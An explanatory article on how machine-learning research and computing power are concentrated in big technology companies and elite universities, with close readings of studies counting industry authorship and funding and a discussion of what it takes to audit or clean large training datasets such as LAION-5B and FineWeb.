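# Concentration of machine-learning research in large technology companies and elite universities, and who can scrutinise datasets

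## Training datasets, and what it takes to inspect one

A training dataset is the collection of examples that a computer program uses to build a machine-learning model. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's output fits the examples. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to machine-learning datasets, compares a model to a very complex formula with millions or billions of parameters, and points out that traces of the dataset stay in the model however people use it later. The behaviour of a model that writes text or makes pictures therefore depends largely on examples that its users never see.

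Researchers who study machine learning claim that a few large technology companies and highly ranked universities produce much of the field's influential work, and that collecting a very large dataset costs far less than checking or cleaning it. If both claims are true, perhaps only a handful of institutions can properly examine the data behind widely used models, and they may have little reason to. Judging whether this is so requires some idea of what a dataset looks like in detail.

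### Two items from two datasets

Models that connect pictures with words learn from pairs of images and captions. In one pair from LAION-5B, a dataset released by the nonprofit group LAION in 2022, the caption is "Green Apple Chair". Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, show this pair as the first result of a search for an armchair that looks like an apple. The caption is alt-text, which a web page's author attaches to an image so that screen-reader software can read it aloud to blind visitors, and it was not written for machine learning. LAION-5B is in effect a very long table that lists each image's caption, web address, height and width, along with a score for how well the picture and text match and scores from automatic detectors of watermarks and sexual content. The images themselves stay on the websites they came from.

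The *FineWeb Datasheet* prints a sample item from FineWeb, a dataset of English web pages from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The sample comes from a recipe site's page on peanut butter and jam crème brûlée, which a crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages) fetched on 15 October 2021. Only a short paragraph of the page remains, 69 tokens long; tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The item also includes the page's address, the crawl date and a program's estimate, 0.949 out of 1, that the text is English. Even this harmless sample names a person, Tony, a chef at Wedgwood who suggested the crushed peanuts. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens, equal to about 217 billion snippets of this length.

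Both datasets draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007 that copies billions of web pages about once a month and lets anyone download them free. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages.

### From checked pictures to scraped pairs

People looked at every picture in older image datasets. The makers of ImageNet, the best known of these datasets, took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They searched the web for pictures in each category, then paid online workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to confirm that each picture showed the object. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

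ImageNet's pictures also came from the web, but people checked them, which separates it from a web-scraped dataset in the usual sense. By 2008, Tiny Images already held 80 million small pictures collected under WordNet terms and not checked by hand, so one method did not simply replace the other at some date. Russakovsky and colleagues thought the many errors in Tiny Images made it less suitable for testing algorithms.

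Human labelling limited the size of datasets, so teams that wanted more data turned to text that already existed. LAION used the alt-text of web images as captions, starting with about 50 billion images in Common Crawl's archive. OpenAI's CLIP model can turn a picture or a caption into a list of numbers, and the LAION team measured how nearly the two lists for each pair pointed in the same direction (their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical). It dropped English pairs below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90 percent of the pairs. The threshold only partly replaced ImageNet's paid workers, because a high score means that the caption and picture match, but is no evidence that the picture is lawful or that the person in it agreed to its use. The team ran separate detectors for sexual and otherwise offensive content, and mostly tagged what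 they flagged instead of deleting it.

The largest collections have since grown well past LAION-5B. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind dataset of 100 billion image-text pairs.

| Dataset | Items | Where the labels or captions came from | Count given by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MS-COCO | 330,000 | people paid to annotate | Schuhmann and colleagues |
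| ImageNet | 14.2 million | categories that paid workers confirmed | Russakovsky and colleagues |
| ALIGN (Google, private) | 1.8 billion | alt-text | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| LAION-5B (open) | 5.85 billion | alt-text, filtered with CLIP | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| WebLI (Google, private) | 10 billion | web text | Wang and colleagues |
| WebLI-100B (Google DeepMind) | 100 billion | alt-text and page titles | Wang and colleagues |

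*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) was an early and wide-ranging statement of concern about this growth. It surveys critical work on datasets for computer vision and language processing, and describes a field that came to dismiss skilled annotation as slow and expensive and to treat bulk collection from the web as a gain. The critics it covers object that some groups of people hardly appear in the data, or appear mainly in stereotypes, and that models can rely on accidental cues that give the right answer for the wrong reason. They also object to datasets built for tasks that make no sense, such as ranking students by IQ from short pieces of their writing. They add that dataset makers record too little about how they collected and labelled the items, and often have no clear right to them.

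Paullada and colleagues argue in their survey that the size of current datasets makes it "intractable to thoroughly scrutinize their contents". They base this on the numbers involved and did not measure it. The claim is limited to thorough scrutiny, as they go on to discuss statistical tools that can at least direct a person to suspicious items. They would prefer smaller datasets, made with more care, and accept that these would take more time, money and effort. They do not connect the problem to the concentration of research in a few institutions.

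### Scrutiny, audit, cleaning and documentation

Writers use several words for examining data, sometimes loosely, and the differences matter when someone asks whether anybody has "checked" a dataset. Suppose a dataset holds one million image-caption pairs, and some of the captions contain private telephone numbers. This is plausible, since *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that handle both images and text, lists places, dates and celebrities' names among the details found in raw alt-text.

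*Dataset scrutiny* is the broadest term, and covers any critical examination of a dataset's contents, origin, labels, legality or effects, by its makers or anyone else. For example, a woman who finds her own phone number in a caption and asks the dataset's makers how it got there is scrutinising the dataset.

A *dataset audit* is a systematic inspection of a dataset, with a report on what the auditor checked, how, and what they found. A day or two of reading can produce a useful estimate. For example, an auditor might draw 1,000 pairs at random from a dataset of one million, read every caption and find 20 telephone numbers. That rate of 2 percent suggests there are about 20,000 in the whole dataset, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12,000 to 31,000.

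*Dataset cleaning* means finding the unwanted items and removing or correcting them. The audit helps much less with this, because it located only 20 numbers and not the other 20,000 or so. Cleaning therefore requires checking all one million captions. In practice a program does this by looking for strings of digits, so it will miss numbers written out in words and delete some harmless product codes.

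*Documentation* is a written account of where the data came from, what it contains and what the makers did to it. A common form is the datasheet, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed as a standard practice. A dataset can be documented accurately without being fully cleaned. The *FineWeb Datasheet* reports that pattern-matching rules replaced email addresses and public IP addresses, and warns that a significant number of toxic or harmful documents remain. A reader can infer that telephone numbers were probably not replaced.

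Random sampling can easily miss rare content, and the gravest kinds of content are often rare. If one pair in 100,000 shows something illegal, a million pairs contain about ten such items, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none. An auditor who finds nothing in 1,000 pairs can say with 95 percent confidence only that the million contain fewer than about 3,000 such items. In a dataset the size of LAION-5B, the same rate would mean 58,500 items. To find rare harms, even an audit has to run some automatic search over the whole dataset, which removes much of the difference in effort between auditing and cleaning.

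### What an inspector needs

An inspector needs access to the data, the resources to examine it, and the freedom to publish findings that the dataset's makers may not like. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) list similar needs for people who audit finished AI models: access to the model, data to test it on, and computing power.

Outsiders may be able to download a dataset's items, only search them, or only read a paragraph about them. Even when anyone can download a model, its training data may not be public. When Hugging Face released FineWeb in 2024, it noted that the training datasets of leading open models, such as Meta's Llama 3, were not public. An open dataset may also have been filtered by a model trained on unreleased data. LAION filtered its image-text pairs with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs that it did not release.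 Only OpenAI can examine those pairs to investigate why the filter favoured some pictures over others.

Inspecting a training dataset takes compute, storage, skilled staff and time. FineWeb fills 44 terabytes. A person who looked at one LAION-5B pair per second, without sleeping, would need about 185 years, which helps explain why checking a dataset takes so much more effort than collecting it. Checking this one also takes language skills, because only 2.32 billion of the pairs have English captions and the rest include more than 100 other languages. One patient person can still do a great deal with a smaller dataset. Paullada and colleagues describe how the artist Pipkin spent hundreds of hours watching the whole of an MIT collection of video clips, and suggested that the workers paid to label such clips may know them better than the curators do.

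How freely people who inspect datasets can publish their findings depends largely on who employs them. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call auditors internal if they have a contract with the organisation they audit, and external if they don't. Internal auditors therefore include outside firms hired for the job, and the organisation under audit often selects and pays them. External auditors choose their own questions, but they struggle to get information, and companies may retaliate once they publish. Ciston also warns that simply downloading some datasets can create legal liability.

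These needs conflict. An engineer at the company that built a dataset may have every file and a large computing budget but no permission to publish, while a university researcher may be free to publish but unable to obtain the data. Goyal and colleagues describe the same choice for models, between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of independent ones with less. Birhane and colleagues hold that an audit must be independent, but a separate team within the same company can meet their test. Meeting it gives little assurance that unfavourable findings will be made public.

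### The argument, link by link

The argument that concentration limits scrutiny has four links, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. *Research is concentrated.* Counts of authors, employers and funders in influential papers bear on this, and so do studies of which institutions make the datasets that everyone else uses.
2. *The concentrated actors hold the access and the resources.* The evidence here is measurements of computing power and staff, and reviews of what developers disclose about their training data.
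3. *Their incentives favour building over checking.* Cost calculations show what checking would take. Interviews, funding records and disputes over critical research give some view of motives.
4. *So less independent scrutiny happens.* Published audits of open datasets show what outsiders have managed to do, and controlled experiments can show how much better an auditor does with more access or compute.

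Much of the counting starts with conferences, where machine-learning researchers publish most of their important work. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the largest and has a track for papers on datasets. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, is the other big general conference. FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, is smaller and also covers law and social science. Birhane and colleagues name it as one of two main venues for the kind of work that includes audits.

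The last link is the hardest to measure. An audit that nobody carried out leaves no record, and there is no less concentrated field of machine learning to compare with this one. Audits that did take place are also hard to count, because companies may inspect their data without publishing anything, and Ciston notes that there is no central repository for recording a dataset's problems.

Scrutiny could also be scarce for reasons that have little to do with concentration. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) liken datasets to infrastructure such as roads and pipes. Once a dataset works well enough to build on, they say, people stop noticing the choices that went into it. They add that the field routinely undervalues dataset work and that textbooks often leave it out. A field made up of equally small laboratories might have the same habits. But Denton and colleagues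 also argue that the turn to ever larger datasets and more compute favoured large technology companies and major research universities, so the two explanations are hard to separate cleanly.

Some of this criticism came from inside a dominant company. Five of that paper's six authors worked at Google Research, as did two of the 2020 survey's five. A dominant company can pay for criticism of its field as well as discourage it, and an author's affiliation does not show which it is doing.

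Outsiders can inspect an open dataset, as a small team did with LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. Birhane and colleagues observe that most companies do not disclose their training data, so auditors study open datasets and try to generalise from them to the industry. The number of published audits could therefore rise for years without anyone outside the companies inspecting the data behind the most widely used models.

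## Counts of authors and funders in influential papers

The most direct way to test whether a few institutions dominate machine-learning research is to count author affiliations and funders across a set of papers. Researchers who have done this report figures from about one paper in ten with company funding to almost four in five with some company tie. Most of that gap comes from which papers they counted and what they accepted as a sign of industry involvement.

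### One hundred highly cited papers

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) used Semantic Scholar, a free database of scientific papers, to select 100 of the most cited papers from the ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Roughly half were from 2008 and 2009, and the rest were from 2018 and 2019. The first version of the study appeared online in June 2021, and the team presented a revised version at FAccT a year later.

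Their main subject was the values of the field. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence in which the authors praised a quality such as accuracy, novelty or efficiency. They also looked for any mention of possible harm, and found it in two of the 100 papers. Alongside this they recorded the employer that each author gave and the funders that the authors acknowledged. The revised version has these results:

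| Share of the highly cited papers | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one company author | 24% | 55% |
| At least one Big Tech author | 13% | 47% |
| Company author or company funding | 45% | 79% |
| Big Tech author or Big Tech funding | 21% | 66% |

"Big Tech" here means fifteen organisations: Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Element AI, Facebook, Google, Huawei, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung and Uber. The list is a little odd, since Element AI was a Canadian start-up and OpenAI was a nonprofit until 2019. Influential research moved into industry and also became concentrated in a smaller group of companies. The number of company papers rose from 24 in 2008/09 to 55 in 2018/19, and the share of them with a Big Tech author rose from about half (13) to about 85 percent (47). The first increase alone would not show concentration, because the additional papers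 could have come from many different companies.

Papers with company funding but no company author (the table's third row minus its first) made up 21 percent of the total in the earlier years and 24 percent in the later ones. Nearly all the growth in company ties therefore came from company employees writing papers, not from companies funding more university work. Big Tech is a partial exception, because the share of papers with Big Tech funding but no Big Tech author rose from 8 to 19 percent.

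Even a slight tie to a company counts. One company employee among ten authors is enough for the first row, and a company grant to one author is enough for the third. The 79 percent figure therefore falls far short of showing that companies controlled four-fifths of the leading research.

Universities remained heavily involved, but 80 percent of the papers with a university author involved an elite university, which Birhane and colleagues define as one of the top 50 in the QS ranking for computer science. They used the 2018 ranking for the later papers and the 2011 ranking, the closest they could get, for the earlier ones. QS counts citations when it ranks departments, so part of this result follows from the definition. The figure combines both periods, so it shows that concentration among universities was high but not whether it changed.

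### How far the sample can be trusted

With about fifty papers in each period, one paper changes a share by about two percentage points. If the papers were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the company share would be about 14 to 37 percent in the earlier period and about 41 to 68 percent in the later one. These intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise, although the size of the rise is uncertain.

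The sample was not random but included nearly all of the most cited papers at two conferences in four years. The database had small errors, such as a paper from 2010 and one withdrawn before publication. The more serious doubt is whether other conferences, other years or a list of 500 papers would give the same results. The sample also leaves out the specialist conferences for computer vision and language processing.

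Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape what the field cares about. That makes sense for studying influence, but researchers also cite papers because they used the software described in them. The sample includes the paper that introduced PyTorch, a programming library created at Meta, and a researcher who builds a model with PyTorch may well cite that paper without taking any ideas from it. Supplying software is a kind of influence, perhaps a large one, but it differs from setting the field's research questions.

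The papers' ages also affect the comparison. Those from 2008 and 2009 had had more than a decade to collect citations, while those from 2018 and 2019 had had two or three years. If company papers collect their citations sooner, the comparison exaggerates the rise. There is some reason to suspect this, because industry publishes on fashionable topics two years earlier than universities on average. Hagendorff and Meding (2020) found this in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, which examined almost 11,000 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and the computer-vision conference CVPR. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023), a study of company-affiliated papers in language processing, divides citations by a paper's age in years. This makes old and new papers easier to compare, but it would not correct for company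 papers collecting citations sooner.

Neglect of harms, including harms to the people whose pictures end up in datasets, seems to be a problem across the field rather than one specific to companies. Birhane and colleagues found that company ties grew and that almost no papers mentioned harms, but they give their figures on harms for the sample as a whole, so those figures don't show whether companies are to blame. Hagendorff and Meding found that industry papers do not lag behind academic ones in considering social impact.

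### Two sets of figures

Higher numbers from the same study still appear in other works. The blog post *Corporate Affiliations and Funding of Machine Learning Papers* (2021) quotes the original preprint, in which the share of company-affiliated papers rose from 24 to 71 percent and the share with a Big Tech author rose from 11 to 58 percent. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), gives the same figures and also reports a rise from 43 to 79 percent for all company ties and a share of 82 percent for elite universities.

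The revised paper gives the lower figures without explanation, so the reason can only be inferred from the pattern of changes. The 2008/09 figures hardly changed. Among 2018/19 papers, the share with any company tie stayed at 79 percent, while the share with a company author fell by 16 points, or about eight papers. This would be expected if the team had first counted some company-funded papers as company-authored and later corrected the error. The thesis also gives 58 percent both for Big Tech authors and for all Big Tech ties, including funding, while the revised paper gives 47 and 66 percent.

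Other annotations also changed. The share of papers that valued efficiency rose from 73 percent in the thesis to 84 percent in the final version. The most likely explanation is that the team rechecked and corrected much of its coding, but this is a guess. The 2022 figures are safer to use, though a headline number changed by 16 points between two analyses of the same hundred papers.

According to the thesis, 81 percent of the papers in 2018/19 had a tie to a university. Teams made up only of company staff could therefore have written at most about a fifth of them, and most of the company papers must have been collaborations.

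### From the top hundred to whole conferences

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used software to extract affiliations from 171,394 papers at 57 computer science conferences. Company participation was fairly steady before 2012, then rose quickly at the AI conferences. The share of papers with at least one company author rose from 10 percent at both ICML and NeurIPS in 2005 to 30 percent at ICML and 35 percent at NeurIPS in 2019. Ahmed and Wahed argue that large companies and elite universities gained ground together, and crowded out lower-ranked universities, because modern methods need so much compute.

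These figures use the same any-author rule as the first row of the table above and come from the same two conferences, so they can be compared with that row more directly than usual. Around 2019, about a third of all the papers and more than half of the most cited ones had at least one author from a company.

In 2008/09, company papers already made up 24 percent of the most cited papers but probably not much more than 10 percent of all papers. Their share of the most cited papers was roughly twice their share of all papers, and this ratio was somewhat lower ten years later. Most of the rise in their share of influential papers therefore matches a general rise in company participation, and there is little sign that their citation advantage grew.

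In *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, an online data dashboard, Poleg counts the AI articles in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, that have at least one company author. These are only a small minority of all AI articles, even in 2025, though Poleg warns that missing affiliations can distort the figures. Subject to that caveat, companies have a small presence in AI research as a whole, a large one at leading conferences and a larger one still among the most-cited papers.

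### Following the money

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, rather than where their authors work. The funding information comes from Scopus, a commercial database of scientific papers, which takes it mainly from the papers' acknowledgements. The study counts a funder as industry if it is neither a public body nor a nonprofit, so despite the title, the category covers companies in general and not only Big Tech. The set includes ICML but not NeurIPS, which was missing from the study's copy of the database.

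Industry-funded papers made up 0.6 percent of the total in 1998, 4 percent in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. Over the last five years of the data, public and nonprofit bodies funded about half the papers, and roughly 40 percent acknowledged no funding.

These shares are far below the others mainly because the method misses research from companies' own laboratories. Google's researchers draw a salary from Google and have no need to thank it for a grant, so a paper they write on their own would normally be counted as "non-funded", like one by a lone graduate student. Acknowledgements are also incomplete. Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figure as a lower bound because authors sometimes forget or omit them, and Hagendorff and Meding found that authors rarely disclose conflicts of interest. The 9 percent is better understood as the share of papers that acknowledge company money than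 as the industry share of research.

Gnewuch and Ruas then compare the citations. They report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers achieved high citation rates, against 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. The percentages match a simple division. The h-index of a group of papers is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the papers have at least *h* citations each, and the h5-index is the same measure over five years. Dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers reproduces the result:

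| Funding | Papers | h5-index | h5-index ÷ papers | Median citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 |

The threshold for "highly cited" therefore differs between rows. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify, a publicly funded one 893 and an unfunded one 380. The measure also favours small groups. Duplicating every unfunded paper, along with its citations, would double the group's size without changing its quality. Its h-index would normally rise by less than double, so its share of "highly cited" papers would fall.

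The six-to-one ratio between industry-funded and unfunded papers therefore has no clear meaning. The medians do not have this flaw, and the median for industry-funded papers is still about twice that for publicly funded papers and almost nine times that for unfunded papers.

Funding type explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citation count. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8 percent, not the 13.3 percent they give. The correlation also does not show that the money produced the citations, because companies presumably prefer to fund groups that already do well.

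The "greater insularity" in the study's full title is also a small effect. Industry-funded papers direct about 2 percent more of their citations to other industry-funded papers than the average paper does, and the tendency to cite papers from the same group is stronger in the other two groups.

### One set of papers, three industry shares

Counting rules matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a year's most influential research consists of ten papers, invented for this example, with authors as follows.

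| Paper | Company authors | University authors | Any company author? | Company share of authors | Company-only team? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0 | yes | 100% | yes |
| B | 3 | 0 | yes | 100% | yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | yes | 50% | no |
| D | 1 | 3 | yes | 25% | no |
| E | 2 | 6 | yes | 25% | no |
| F | 1 | 4 | yes | 20% | no |
| G, H, I, J | 0 | 3 or 4 each | no | 0% | no |
| **Industry share** | | | **60%** | **32%** | **20%** |

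Under the any-author rule, six of the ten are industry papers. The industry share is 32 percent if each paper counts in proportion to its company authors, and 20 percent if only papers by company-only teams count. All three figures are correct, so a writer could make industry look strong or weak by choosing among them.

The counting rules can also produce different trends. Suppose a professor joins the teams behind papers A and B, and nothing else changes. The any-author share stays at 60 percent and the proportional share falls to 27.5 percent, while the company-only share falls from 20 percent to zero. A newspaper relying on the company-only share could report that industry had disappeared from influential research, even though the companies were doing as much as before.

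The best rule depends on the purpose. The any-author rule shows how far companies are involved but overstates their control. The company-only rule shows how much work companies do without a university partner, who might insist on releasing data or describing it properly. However, it leaves out collaborations, which may be the most important papers. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) criticises the usual practice of measuring a group's influence by its share of papers at prestigious conferences, and instead traces how ideas spread from companies and universities. Gnewuch and Ruas, summarising research of this kind, note that the work with the greatest impact came from collaborations between companies and universities.

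### The fall among the most cited papers

The distinction matters for some recent figures that seem to contradict the overall picture. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey of the field, the number of industry papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. A drop that large between two lists of 100 is unlikely to be chance.

Google appears on seven of the 2024 papers, but the industry category contains only six, so at least one Google paper must be in another category. In the same report, Stanford HAI sorts the notable AI models of 2025 into industry (87), industry-academia collaborations (5), academia (1) and other (2), so a model that Google built with a university would not count as industry. If Stanford HAI sorts papers the same way, the fall in industry papers from 19 to 6 covers only papers that companies wrote without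 university partners. The 2024 list contains at least seven papers with a company author and may contain many more.

Put side by side, the main counts measure quite different things:

| Study | Papers counted | What counts as industry | Latest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birhane and colleagues | highly cited, ICML and NeurIPS | company author or funder | 79% (2018/19) |
| Birhane and colleagues | highly cited, ICML and NeurIPS | any company author | 55% (2018/19) |
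| Ahmed and Wahed | all papers, ICML and NeurIPS | any company author | 30% and 35% (2019) |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | all papers, ten conferences | acknowledged company funder | 9% (2022) |
| Stanford HAI | the 100 most cited AI papers | industry, probably without collaborations | 6% (2024) |

The figures in the last column fall mostly because the definitions get stricter, so they don't show a collapse in industry research over time. The only falls that come from one source using one method are the drop from 19 to 6 papers and the drop in acknowledged funding from 11 to 9 percent.

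### What the preprints add

Conference papers and citation lists come out slowly, so some researchers count preprints, which authors post online before peer review. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected papers from the artificial-intelligence category of arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. They found 12,520 papers for 2021, 14,805 for 2022, 21,847 for 2023, 33,061 for 2024 and 44,832 for 2025. Annual output more than tripled in four years, and universities still produced the largest share.

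To sort this many papers, Maganur and Kejriwal gave the authors' affiliations to a language model, which labelled each paper academic, industry, mixed or unknown. They tested three models on 100 hand-verified records, and the models got 86 to 91 percent right. Error rates of 9 to 14 percent are large compared with the changes that such a study is meant to detect. In a sample record they published, the model lists "Computer Science Engineering" as a separate institution from Arizona State University, but the final label, "mixed", is still correct because one author worked at IBM.

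Papers with unknown affiliations are a bigger difficulty because they make up a large share of the total. Many preprints give no affiliation that a program can recognise, and Maganur and Kejriwal added a second step that looks for clues in email addresses. Suppose 100 preprints divide into 55 academic, 10 industry, 10 mixed and 25 unknown. Companies are then known to have contributed to 20 percent of all the papers, or 27 percent of those with a known affiliation, but their true share of all the papers could be anywhere from 20 to 45 percent. If company authors are more or less likely than academics to leave out their employer, or if this changes from year to year, the trend will be wrong as well.

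Maganur and Kejriwal also compare the amount of collaboration between companies and universities with the amount expected if authors chose partners at random. If one author in five worked for a company, random pairing would make 32 percent of two-author papers mixed. In every major subfield, they find less collaboration than random pairing would produce. This is unsurprising, since people tend to write with colleagues at their own workplace. But it suggests that, although joint papers are common among the most cited, university researchers in general have not gained much access to company laboratories through joint work.

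### Why the number might have fallen

Industry funding may have fallen after 2020 because companies stopped publishing much of their best work. Gnewuch and Ruas lean towards this explanation, and suggest that companies now prefer preprints and their own websites, which are cheaper and quicker than conferences. The explanation fits with industry having made over 90 percent of notable models in 2025, since it clearly still had research to describe.

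Gnewuch and Ruas's data end in 2022, and their examples came too late to explain a decline that began in 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the last weeks of 2022, and Meta's LLaMA report appeared in February 2023. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention the pandemic and corporate cost-cutting, which fit the dates better. Also, a company that gives fewer grants to universities may still be publishing its own research.

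The fall could also come from growth in the number of papers by others. A list of the 100 most cited papers has a fixed length, so company papers can lose places without becoming fewer or worse. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of AI preprints grew by a factor of 2.2. If companies had published as many papers as before, all the growth had come from others, and every paper had kept the same chance of reaching the list, industry's 19 places would have shrunk to about 8 or 9, most of the way to the actual six. These assumptions are extreme, because many of the new papers were surely minor and companies probably wrote some of them, but dilution could still explain a large part of the fall. Stanford HAI also reports that China's count among the 100 most cited papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, so the competition for places has changed in other ways too.

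Finally, companies may have found more partners. Papers that an all-Google team would have written in 2022 may have had a university co-author in 2024, which would put them in another category. The Google count shows that some company papers are outside the industry column, but not that more of them are than before. Counting the top 100 papers with any company author in each year would settle this, and would be easy to do from the same lists.

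All three could be true at once, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed to the fall. Withdrawal and dilution together seem more plausible than reclassification alone, which would require about a dozen formerly company-only papers to have gained university authors in two years. The number of top papers that companies write by themselves has definitely declined, but this does not show that company involvement in influential research has declined by the same amount, or at all.

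The explanations have opposite implications for the scrutiny of datasets. If universities are producing more of the influential work, more people outside the companies have the skills to examine training data, and perhaps the standing to insist on seeing it. But if companies are not publishing their best work, outsiders lose papers that might at least have described the data used.

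## Who has the computing power, the staff and the models

University researchers write most AI papers, but companies build nearly all notable models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 (91.6 percent) came from industry and one came from academia alone. OpenAI built 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models and academia produced none, according to the paper *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

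Staff at the research group Epoch AI choose the notable models by hand, looking for record performance, historical importance or many citations, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. These criteria affect the result, because performance records often go to whoever can afford the largest training runs and citations build up slowly. Stanford HAI used the list as it stood on 12 February 2026, when a model from December 2025 had had only about two months to be cited. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so a 2025 university model that becomes influential may still join the list. Universities trained far more than one model that year, but nearly all were too small or too specialised to qualify.

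The choice of counting rule makes little difference for models, although it matters a lot for papers. Tsinghua University appears on four of the 2025 models and the University of Illinois on three, mostly as partners. Counting the five collaborations between companies and universities as academic raises the academic share from 1 percent to 6 percent.

### How the gap opened

Academic laboratories made about 65 percent of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). By 2022, teams made up only of company staff were making about 81 percent. The paper counts a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for models of its time. It uses an earlier version of Epoch AI's database, which held about 650 models, and leaves out those that qualified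 for the database only because many people used them, since a company with millions of customers can meet that test much more easily than a university.

The gap was widest for self-supervised models, which learn from raw text or pictures without human labels. ProtT5-XXL, the largest such model from an academic-led team, used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but its compute was less than 1 percent of that used for the largest industry model. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to money, a shortage of specialist engineers in universities, and several leading AI companies' businesses renting out computers. They add that academics work on a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what academics want to study.

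They also compared the hardware that research teams reported using in papers at NeurIPS 2021. Industry teams reported equipment about five times as powerful as that of other teams, measured by the chips' peak number of operations per second. Around 30 percent of industry teams had better equipment than the best academic teams. It is unclear how many papers this comparison covers. A caption gives 2,333, roughly the size of the whole conference, while the methods description gives a random sample of 519, from which they could work out the compute of 109 models. The comparison also uses averages, which a few very large projects can raise greatly.

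### What most researchers use

Most research on large models needs only a few chips. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and found 5,889 about foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. They used a language model to extract the number and type of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in machine learning. They also surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers.

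The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a small number of projects used far more than the rest. Hao and colleagues found no strong relationship between the amount of compute a paper used and whether its senior author worked at a university or a company. Citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs. They were more strongly related to total computing speed, which also depends on how fast each chip is, and companies dominated the top of the range for computing speed.

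This result is compatible with the fivefold gap at NeurIPS. That gap is an average across a conference, while this result mostly describes typical papers in a field where researchers can adapt or test a model that somebody else has trained. The model used most often was Llama, whose parameters Meta lets people download. Only 13 percent of the papers focused on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large general dataset. Those papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Models also learn from web-scraped data during pre-training, so researchers who want to study how such data affects a model work where the compute divide is widest.

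The data have large gaps, since only 16.5 percent of the papers gave a number of GPUs. In the 312 surveyed papers, human readers found the number in 172 and the language model found it in 116. When Hao and colleagues could compare a paper's figure with its author's answer, 46 percent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments they left out. There is little evidence for the link their introduction makes between more GPUs and higher acceptance rates. Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes its rejected papers, and the accepted and rejected papers there used very similar amounts of compute.

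Among language-processing conference papers that reported their hardware, the share using one or two GPUs fell from 49.5 percent in 2020 to 35.9 percent in 2025, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Most of the shift was to using three to eight GPUs, which many university groups can manage. Only 11.7 percent of the 2025 papers used nine or more.

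### Does less compute mean less scrutiny?

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the compute divide will reduce scrutiny of influential models. Companies build most of the compute-intensive models and share less of their work than universities do, so outsiders have less to test. University researchers would otherwise make good critics, because they have no stake in the product, tenure protects some of them, and they advance their careers by publishing what they find.

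Companies also examine their own models, and Besiroglu and colleagues accept that they have reasons to. A company sees how its model behaves with real users, and finding faults may help it sell a better product. But customers and regulators often do not understand the risks well enough to demand safer models. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall on society and cost the company little. A company may also gain more by releasing a model first than by testing it for longer.

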